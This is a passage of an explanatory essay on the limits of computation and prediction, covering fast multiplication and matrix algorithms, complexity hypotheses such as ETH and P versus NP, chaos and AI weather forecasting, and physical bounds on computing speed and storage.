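The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two three-digit numbers take nine small multiplications and two *n*-digit numbers take *n*². In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he believed no method could do fundamentally better. Mathematicians had suspected this since antiquity, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a fundamentally faster method.

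Karatsuba replaced one multiplication with a few additions, which are much quicker for long numbers. To find 23 × 41, the school method works out 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method needs only three products:

- 2 × 4 = 8
- 3 × 1 = 3
- (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25

The two missing products add up to 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

The same trick works on the two halves of a long number, then on the halves of those halves, and so on. Each time the numbers double in length, the work triples instead of quadrupling. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers, whose length is one digit doubled ten times, takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small multiplications instead of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. For *n*-digit numbers, the work grows as about *n*^1.585. The programming language Python switches to Karatsuba's method at around 630 digits.

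Karatsuba needed no instrument or data that the ancient Greeks lacked, so a good idea was almost enough by itself to overcome this supposed limit. Few people probably had much reason to look for a faster method before there were computers, so the centuries without one were weaker evidence for Kolmogorov's belief than they had seemed.

Later methods use the Fourier transform. To multiply 1234 by 5678, treat the digits as the coefficients of two polynomials, *x*³ + 2*x*² + 3*x* + 4 and 5*x*³ + 6*x*² + 7*x* + 8, which equal the two numbers when *x* is 10. The value of their product at any *x* is the value of one polynomial times the value of the other. The computer therefore evaluates both polynomials at enough values of *x*, multiplies the results in pairs, and recovers the coefficients of the product, which are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens gives 7,006,652. Multiplying the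 polynomials directly would again mean multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, does the conversions in about *n* log *n* steps for *n*-digit numbers.

Multiplying long numbers this way needs extra steps to keep the arithmetic exact. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the total to about *n* log *n* log log *n* in 1971, and Martin Fürer removed most of the last factor in 2007. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n*, which most experts believed was the best possible.

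In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about

*n* (log *n*)^(1 − ε)

steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². The bound holds in two standard models, a Turing machine with several tapes and a circuit of simple logic gates. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of the other results released with it were at least supposed to be true.

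In *What AI math is like*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains how the algorithm reduces computation. It arranges the data in a grid with many dimensions, whose lengths are different prime numbers. It can then do parts of many small Fourier transforms simultaneously, using a simpler operation called a Walsh transform. In an enormous batch of Walsh transforms, a little of the computation can be shared.

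Because ε is so small, the saving is tiny. Even without overheads, the new algorithm would take half as long as the old one only for numbers whose length *n* had a logarithm of 2^(2^182). By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has a logarithm of about 266. Harvey still calls the improvement huge, because any fixed power of log *n* eventually outgrows log log *n*, and the whole advance from 1971 to 2019 was only a factor of log log *n*. The result also reopened the question of the smallest possible power of log *n*, which Harvey suggests calling the "exponent of integer multiplication". Most experts had taken it to be 1.

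Harvey understands the 2019 algorithm as well as anyone, but after two weeks of hard work with help from an AI, Claude Fable 5.1, he understood only a small fraction of the new paper. The AI could answer detailed questions about all of it within minutes. Rees thought that some truths might always be beyond human minds, but so far the new paper's result looks more like one that people grasp slowly.

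### AI finds where the limits are

A faster algorithm shows that a problem can be solved with less computation than earlier methods used. Finding the minimum also requires proving a lower bound, an amount of computation that no algorithm can go below. Mathematicians had made little progress on such proofs for decades, but in November 2026 AI models produced several within days.

OpenAI's October release had also included a new Fourier transform algorithm, which reduced the usual *n* log *n* steps by a factor of (log *n*)^ε, with ε = 10⁻¹³. On a million samples, that saves about three steps in ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that it had no practical value for the time being, but wondered whether larger improvements would follow. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that *n* times the square root of log *n* steps are enough, to within a factor of an arbitrarily small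 power of log *n*, and that no method of the same kind can do better.

In the linear circuit model, as described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), each step multiplies two available numbers by constants and adds the results, and an algorithm is measured by its number of steps. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that *n* log *n* steps are necessary if no constant is larger than one. His theorem still holds, so the new circuits must contain larger constants. The new lower bound applies to constants of any size, so making them larger still cannot get below it. With a million samples, the FFT's factor of log *n* is about 20 and the new method's factor is roughly 4.5, which limits the saving to a factor of four or five, however good the program. Maier expects phones and hospital scanners to keep the FFT, because real computers spend most of their time moving data, which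 the model ignores.

The result on matrices surprised people in the opposite direction. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The obvious method computes each entry of the product from a row of one table and a column of the other, so two tables with *n* rows and columns take about *n*³ multiplications. Strassen cut this to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached about *n*^2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many experts expected someone to reach 2 eventually. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For tables with 1,000 rows, *n*³ is a billion, *n*^(9/4) is about 5.6 million and *n*² is a million.

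OpenAI had found a method with exponent 9/4 in October. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that human researchers then showed that arguments of the same type could not go lower, though a completely different approach still might. The November proof rules that out by contradiction. It starts from networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Anyone with an algorithm whose exponent was below 9/4 could use it to shrink such a network repeatedly, until it was smaller than another proof allows. The proof models algorithms as arithmetic circuits, whose steps add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers.

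Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the existence of such a lower bound than by its value, because he had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be almost as hard as settling P versus NP.

The same week Anthropic and OpenAI, about four hours apart, released proofs that VP differs from VNP. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. It concerns two quantities that are easy to confuse. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row,

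determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, both formulas take every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiply the chosen numbers together, and add up the products. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the 3-by-3 table of the numbers 1 to 9, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

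A table with 20 rows has 20! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn most of the table into zeros and finish in a few thousand steps. This doesn't work for the permanent, and the number of steps in the best known method roughly doubles with each extra row. The permanent is useful for counting job assignments. If a table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

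VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that small arithmetic circuits can compute, where "small" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The new proofs show that no small arithmetic circuit computes the permanent, whoever designs it. They do not cover methods that also work on the individual bits of a number, which a computer can do.

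### P versus NP

People have proved much less about methods that work on bits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a finished sudoku is easy to check, but a large one can be very hard to solve. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a quick method for finding one. If P and NP differ, some of these problems have no quick method that always works, even for a superintelligence.

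At the end of November 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still treat P ≠ NP as an assumption in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks a proof will need new mathematical methods, according to Zhang (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

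The matrix proof also implies that a circuit of ordinary logic gates, a model of real computer hardware, cannot test whether all the words in a list are different unless its size grows slightly faster than the length of the list. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, confirms this with a proof in Lean. Before the matrix proof, the best such bounds for any explicit problem in NP were only about three gates per bit of input. Proving that P ≠ NP this way would require a much stronger bound, showing that for some problem in NP the number of gates grows faster than *n*², *n*³, *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of the input length *n*.

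### The exponential time hypothesis

Many results about hard problems depended on a stronger assumption, which turned out to be false. Suppose there are *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its specified position. The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. All the rules are given, so a clever mind has much more to reason from than it would with a padlock that gives no clues. Many tasks in scheduling and chip design can be rewritten as 3-SAT problems.

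Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms cut this to about 1.308ⁿ, which for 100 switches means roughly half a trillion steps instead of 10³⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is some fixed factor above 1 by which the work must grow with each extra switch, whatever the algorithm.

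The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed several such assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He admitted that nobody could be sure they were true, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

Ten years later AI did. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that ETH is false, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared within a day. Anthropic reports that a Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies have checked proofs in Lean. The number of steps is about

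2^(*c* *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *c* is a constant. As *n* increases, log log *n* divided by √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the growth for each extra switch eventually falls below any fixed factor above 1.

Xu (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves helped examine OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler refutation a month later by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary. People might therefore have refuted ETH without AI, although looking for a proof is much easier once someone has shown that the statement is true.

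The new algorithms refute ETH, but Brunner and colleagues point out that an older and weaker hypothesis, proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, is consistent with them and can replace ETH in most arguments. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps or fewer, and the same holds for any other power of *n* below 1. ETH had ruled out any algorithm substantially faster than 2^√*n* for finding the shortest route through *n* points on a flat map. The older hypothesis still rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*^0.49) steps. But it is also a conjecture, and it could be refuted in the same way.

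| Common belief before 2026 | Result by December 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* log *n* steps | False: slightly fewer are enough | Turing machines with several tapes; logic circuits |
| A Fourier transform takes about *n* log *n* steps | False: the answer is about *n* √(log *n*) | Linear circuits |
| Multiplying matrices takes little more than *n*² steps | False: the exponent is 9/4 | Arithmetic circuits |
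| No small circuit computes the permanent (VP ≠ VNP) | True | Arithmetic circuits |
| The work for 3-SAT grows by at least a fixed factor per switch (ETH) | False | Ordinary computers |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Ordinary computers |

Experts were wrong about four of the five beliefs that AI has settled. In three cases, a faster method existed than they expected, and in the fourth, about matrices, they hoped for more than is possible. The five are not a fair sample, since surprising results attract the most attention, but they show that agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a proof.

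### Algorithms for impossible sizes

The new 3-SAT algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic because they are faster only for problems too large to exist.

Some algorithms that are faster in theory are slower in practice because of overheads. For example, an algorithm that takes 10³⁰ × *n* steps beats one that takes *n*² steps only when *n* is above 10³⁰. Clever ways of organising the work often add a large overhead, and researchers who only want to prove a theorem have no reason to reduce it.

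The formula for an algorithm's running time can also keep it from being useful, even when the constant in it is small. Suppose that the constant *c* in the new running time for 3-SAT were 1. For a million switches, log log *n* / √(log *n*) is about 0.97, so the algorithm would take about 2^(0.97*n*) steps. The older algorithms take 1.308ⁿ steps, which is about 2^(0.39*n*). The new algorithm would take fewer steps only when *n* is above about 2⁵⁵⁰, and nobody could write down a problem that large, since the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same family can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

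A galactic algorithm can still lead to a useful one, because it shows that people were wrong about what is possible. In seven weeks, the reduction in steps for the Fourier transform grew from three in ten trillion to a possible factor of four or five, at least on paper. Most of the recent algorithms are galactic, but Buterin notes that some are not.

### Good enough answers

Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and people rarely need either. A delivery company that wants a short route through 1,000 towns will be content with one that is close to the shortest, and a simple method guarantees a route at most twice as long:

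1. Connect all the towns with the shortest possible network of straight roads. This is quick, and the network is shorter than the best route, because removing one leg of the best route leaves a network that connects every town.
2. Walk all the way round the network and back to the start, using each road twice. This walk is less than twice as long as the best route.
3. Skip every town that the walk has already visited and go straight to the next new one. A straight line is never longer than a detour, so the route only gets shorter.

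In 1976 Nicos Christofides improved the guarantee from twice the length of the shortest route to one and a half times. In the 1990s, mathematicians showed that for towns on a flat map, people can get as close to the shortest route as they like in a time that grows only as a power of the number of towns. People can often find the exact answer too. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip and proved that it was the shortest. This didn't contradict any lower bound for the worst cases, because that map was not one of them.

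Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Someone who sets the switches in a 3-SAT problem by tossing coins will satisfy seven eighths (87.5 per cent) of the rules on average, because each rule involves three switches and only one of their eight possible settings breaks it. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly, even for problems where some setting satisfies every rule. So if P ≠ NP, no mind has a quick method that always satisfies 88 per cent of the rules in such problems.

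### When people rely on hardness

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and seem hard to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant. Nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved that it's impossible.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They withheld the details and wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In this case, intelligence weakened a limit that people had relied on for security but had never proved.

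Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make such codes safe, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, while a code needs nearly every key to be hard to find. There is one code, though, that no mind can break. The sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by its own random number of places, and the receiver has the same list of numbers. Shannon proved in the 1940s that the coded message reveals only the original's length. An eavesdropper who intercepts five letters can find a list of shifts that turns them into "peace" and another that turns them into "fight", and has no reason to prefer either. But each number can be used only once, so the two sides must share a secret list as long as everything they will ever write to each other.

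## Does unpredictability limit even a perfect reasoner?

Forecasters can lack information that reasoning can't supply. Even if they know every law that governs a system and reason without mistakes, they may not know its present state precisely enough to predict its future.

### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Suppose that an error doubles in every period of length *T*. An error that starts at size *e* reaches *E*, the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, after a time

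*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

Halving the starting error extends the forecast only by the time errors take to double. A millionfold improvement in precision extends it by log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, doubling times. If errors double every day, that is about 20 days, and another millionfold improvement adds about 20 more.

A simple rule shows how unpredictability can limit even a perfect reasoner. The rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011… and then 0.11…. Someone who knows the first twenty digits knows the starting number to within about one part in a million. After twenty steps those digits are gone, and the leading digit is one that nobody measured. The rule involves no chance, but reasoning cannot supply that digit because the first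 twenty give no clue to it.

### Why better instruments are not enough

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that such an intellect needs exact data, which no physical agent can have. Instruments are imprecise, computers round numbers off, and outside forces disturb the system. Even without these problems, quantum uncertainty limits how small the error can be.

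Chaos can quickly make even the smallest possible measurement error matter. Suppose that the error in a pinball's position grows fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom would then exceed a centimetre after 12 bounces, so even a superintelligence with ideal instruments could not predict which pins the ball would hit much after that.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that any system known to be chaotic offers diminishing returns to intelligence. This is right for detailed forecasts, but how much it matters depends on how fast errors grow. The orbits of the Earth and its neighbours are chaotic, for example, but errors in predicting them take roughly ten million years to grow tenfold.

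Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. If the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty, a superintelligence could not predict exactly how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. A computer copy of a brain might also have to simulate details smaller than whole neurons. Heninger and Johnson say these questions are partly unsolved. People give the same answer to seven times eight every time, so the brain must suppress small disturbances for many purposes. A manipulator who only needs to persuade most people also doesn't have to predict how any particular person will respond.

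### Acting without a forecast

An agent can sometimes control a system it cannot predict. Nobody can tell which way an upright broomstick will fall, but many people can balance one on a palm. Suppose the stick's tilt doubles at every step, and the person measures it to within one degree and pushes it back by the measured amount. The remaining tilt is at most one degree, which grows to at most two before the next push. The person can repeat this indefinitely with the same precision. Predicting the tilt of an untouched stick to within two degrees after 20 steps would require a first measurement accurate to about two millionths of a degree.

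Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. This is true of the motion of three bodies under gravity, which Amodei uses as an example of unpredictability. Between 1982 and 1985, NASA used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to redirect a solar-wind probe to a comet.

Controlling an unpredictable system requires frequent measurements and interventions strong enough to work in time. From 1962 to 1983, US government researchers tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them, but they could not tell whether it worked because untreated hurricanes often changed in the same way. A controller therefore still needs to be able to predict somewhat, at least over the time an intervention takes to work. Controlling people instead of predicting them also requires power over them.

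Another option is to choose a plan that does not depend on the forecast. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with 37 numbers it wins a bet on red 19 times in 37. After 10,000 such bets of one pound each, it can expect to be £270 ahead, give or take about £100, and it loses money in only about one in 300 such runs. An early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by the researcher Kaj Sotala, quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that poker and warfare are very uncertain, yet the best moves reliably improve the chance of success.

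Averages are often easier to predict than single events. According to Science News' *Improved three-week weather forecasts could save lives from disaster*, forecasters now predict average conditions three to four weeks ahead, and groups such as the Red Cross have started using these forecasts to plan where to put supplies. Heninger and Johnson accept that many chaotic systems have predictable statistics, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably, and others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

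### How much room is there above human forecasters?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that the limit on prediction is also a limit on intelligence. He says that beyond a certain time, forecasts become too uncertain for anyone to base intelligent decisions on, even with more computing power. Sotala replies that the existence of a limit does not mean humans are anywhere near it.

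Sotala's evidence is a forecasting tournament run by psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. The superforecasters had no special data and mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so other forecasters had not been using much of the information they had. The tournament does not show how much the superforecasters themselves could improve.

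Sotala concluded in a draft paper that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice. The revised paper's summary claims only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The evidence better supports this second claim.

Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein took this to mean that the task is impossible, and asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But experts also do badly when they get little feedback, and an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a forecast was right. Political experts may have failed because history is chaotic or because they had no good way to practise, and we cannot tell which from their results alone. Weather is a better test because forecasters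 learn the next day whether they were right, and physicists know the main equations.

### Why two weeks?

Forecasters often say that nobody can predict the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. A fixed doubling time sets no final limit, because a better measurement always extends the forecast.

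The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a final limit, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a gust soon spoils the forecast of a cloud, which later spoils the forecast of a storm. In turbulent air, a swirl half as wide changes in about 0.63 of the time (2^(−2/3)). Suppose that errors take five days to spread from the second-largest weather patterns to the largest, 0.63 times as long to make the step before that, and so on down to the tiniest swirls. The whole journey takes

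5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

A more precise measurement makes the error start at a smaller scale, where each step takes minutes or seconds, so even infinitely many extra steps add almost no time to the forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a horizon that stays fixed "no matter how small the initial uncertainty". Under the doubling rule, by contrast, each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by a fixed amount. The sum is a simplification, since real winds follow the turbulent pattern only at scales below about 400 kilometres.

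Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested the idea with a conventional model that calculates the weather from physics. They started forecasts with errors from today's size down to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily as the errors were cut to a tenth of today's size. Further cuts helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the model, tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms and heavy rain, where they can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours.

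The exact number of days depends on how much error makes a forecast useless. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures describe models of the atmosphere, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with a small change at the start.

### A month of weather, with hindsight

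Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, two a day. After each run they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which changes to the starting data would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. Repeating this hundreds of times cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases they adjusted the starting data to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and were useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

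The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in weather data. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state could have followed the real weather for a month.

But they chose each starting state after seeing what happened. Under the doubling rule, someone can find a starting number that produces any series of future digits by writing those digits down in order, but this does not make the series predictable. Hiding the answer in GraphCast's starting data was more difficult, because the data held only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. It was not impossible, though, because the weather at one moment is much like the weather six hours later.

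When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reports that experts warn the adjusted data may not match the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such data in advance.

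Selz and Craig raise a more basic objection, that AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. In some of the six models they tested, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, which would mean that better measurement could extend forecasts without limit. In others, tiny errors grew quickly, but only because of rounding noise, and in two models the fast growth disappeared on a different kind of chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models also missed the rapid early growth. Models that lack the butterfly effect are poor evidence about whether it limits real forecasts.

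### Why do AI models forecast so well?

The same flaw may help explain why AI models are good at forecasting. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained AI models on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, representing large weather patterns and small disturbances. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted those variables about seven times as well as models trained on the full data. They had learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their rapidly growing errors.

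Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Some of that difference may come from errors building up over 24 times as many steps.

AI models have also got round a supposed limit on learning from past weather. An older estimate was that forecasting from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data, assuming the forecaster looks for a past day almost identical to today and copies what came next. AI models could learn from about 40 years of data because they can generalise, for example by applying what happened in one region to another. The estimate may still hold for the copying method, much as Abbe's limit holds for ordinary microscopes.

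### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the past 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade. The model achieved it without new satellites, by learning more from existing records, including those of nearly 5,000 storms. Its data are about 100 times coarser than the data conventional models use to forecast a storm's strength. DeepMind says it does not fully understand why such coarse data are enough, but the findings of Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest an answer.

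The model has also done well at forecasting storms in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the center did. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the center's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to avoid abrupt changes in their forecasts, which would make evacuations harder to plan. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted Louisiana.

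DeepMind's model also runs 1,000 versions of each storm and maps the chance of dangerous winds in each place. A mayor who doesn't know where the storm will go can still decide to evacuate a town that has a 20 per cent chance of a direct hit.

These successes show that hurricane forecasters could have made much better predictions from the data they had. But five-day forecasts are too short to test the two-week horizon. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains that errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters in everyday forecasting.

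Useful forecasts of daily weather now reach nine or ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and others, in which reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's size extended useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. That result and Selz and Craig's figure of 12 to 13 days suggest that a perfect reasoner with nearly perfect instruments could add roughly three to six days. If Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, and someone finds a way to identify their starting states in advance, the gain would be about 18 days.

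## How much could a very large civilisation compute, and how long could it grow?

A better forecast needs computing power as well as good measurements. The lower bounds described earlier set the minimum number of steps a task needs, and physics limits how many steps a given amount of matter and energy can supply. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, by the physicist Carlo Beenakker (2007), lists three physical limits: nobody can send information faster than light, erase it without giving off heat, or process it faster than the available energy allows. Physics also limits how much information can be stored.

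### Energy and speed

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics, and the simplest case takes four steps.

1. A system with one exact energy never changes in a way that anyone could observe, so a bit that is going to flip has to combine at least two energies. Take equal parts of energy 0 and energy *E*₁.
2. The two parts oscillate at different rates, and one gains *E*₁/*h* cycles a second on the other, where *h* is Planck's constant.
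3. After half a cycle, or *h*/(2*E*₁) seconds, they are exactly out of step, and the 0 has become a 1.
4. The bit's average energy is *E* = *E*₁/2, so the flip takes *h*/(4*E*) seconds.

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least *h*/(4*E*) to reach a fully distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. It can therefore make at most 4*E*/*h* such changes per second, which physicists usually write as 2*E*/(πħ), with ħ = *h*/(2π).

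The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this rule to one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. If all its mass served as energy, *E* = *mc*² would be 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and

2*E*/πħ = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Splitting the energy among a thousand parts would not increase the total speed, because each part would run a thousandth as fast. Real computers leave almost all of this energy in the mass of their atoms. Lloyd estimates that ordinary solid matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

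In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Stephen Jordan (2017) accepts the theorem but denies that it limits how fast a computer can work. Lloyd assumed that each operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one, but Jordan designed a quantum computer for which this isn't true. Its counter, which records how far the program has got, covers a huge number of steps at once. Each step therefore leaves the computer in nearly the same state, just as a long train that moves forward by one carriage still occupies nearly the same stretch of track.

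Jordan adds at least a million idle steps before and after a million-step program, so that the counter can start entirely before the program and finish almost entirely after it. The computer passes through only a few fully distinguishable states, and a billion-step program would not need more of them. So there is no upper limit on the number of operations per second for each unit of energy.

This does not make computers infinitely fast. If the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, Jordan's longer programs need less energy but do not run faster. Nobody knows whether such a machine could tolerate noise. Jordan expects other physical facts to restore a limit. For example, light needs about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms in a solid. If each of the 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram holds one bit and must exchange a signal for every operation, the kilogram can perform at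 most about 10⁴³ operations a second, whatever its energy.

Beenakker had written that once a computer reached the physical limits, "no amount of human ingenuity" could produce a faster one. Ten years later Jordan found that the limit on speed depends partly on how the computer works, so Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is an estimate and not a proven ceiling.

### Size and storage

A memory of *n* bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable states. An object's entropy measures how many states it can be in, so its capacity in bits is its maximum entropy divided by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd's kilogram would have the most states if all of it turned into radiation, at about 590 million degrees. It could then store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ on a large hard disk today. It would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd admits that nobody knows how to control it.

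That figure depends on which kinds of particles exist. Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general bound in 1981. An object of radius *R* and energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

where *c* is the speed of light. A rough version of the argument uses black holes, which have an entropy and a temperature like other objects. A black hole of radius *R* has temperature ħ*c*/(4π*kR*). If someone drops in an object of about the same size with energy *E*, the hole's entropy rises by the energy divided by the temperature, or 4π*kRE*/ħ*c*. The object's own entropy disappears from the outside world. Total entropy cannot fall, so the object cannot have had more entropy than the hole gained. Bekenstein's more careful argument gives half as much.

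The bound for Lloyd's litre is about 10⁴² bits, far more than radiation could store. Only black holes reach the bound. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of only about 10⁻²⁷ metres, so it would hold just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Adding matter to a litre of space raises its capacity until the litre contains about seven times the mass of the Earth. It then becomes a black hole holding about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, the most any litre can hold.

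### Heat

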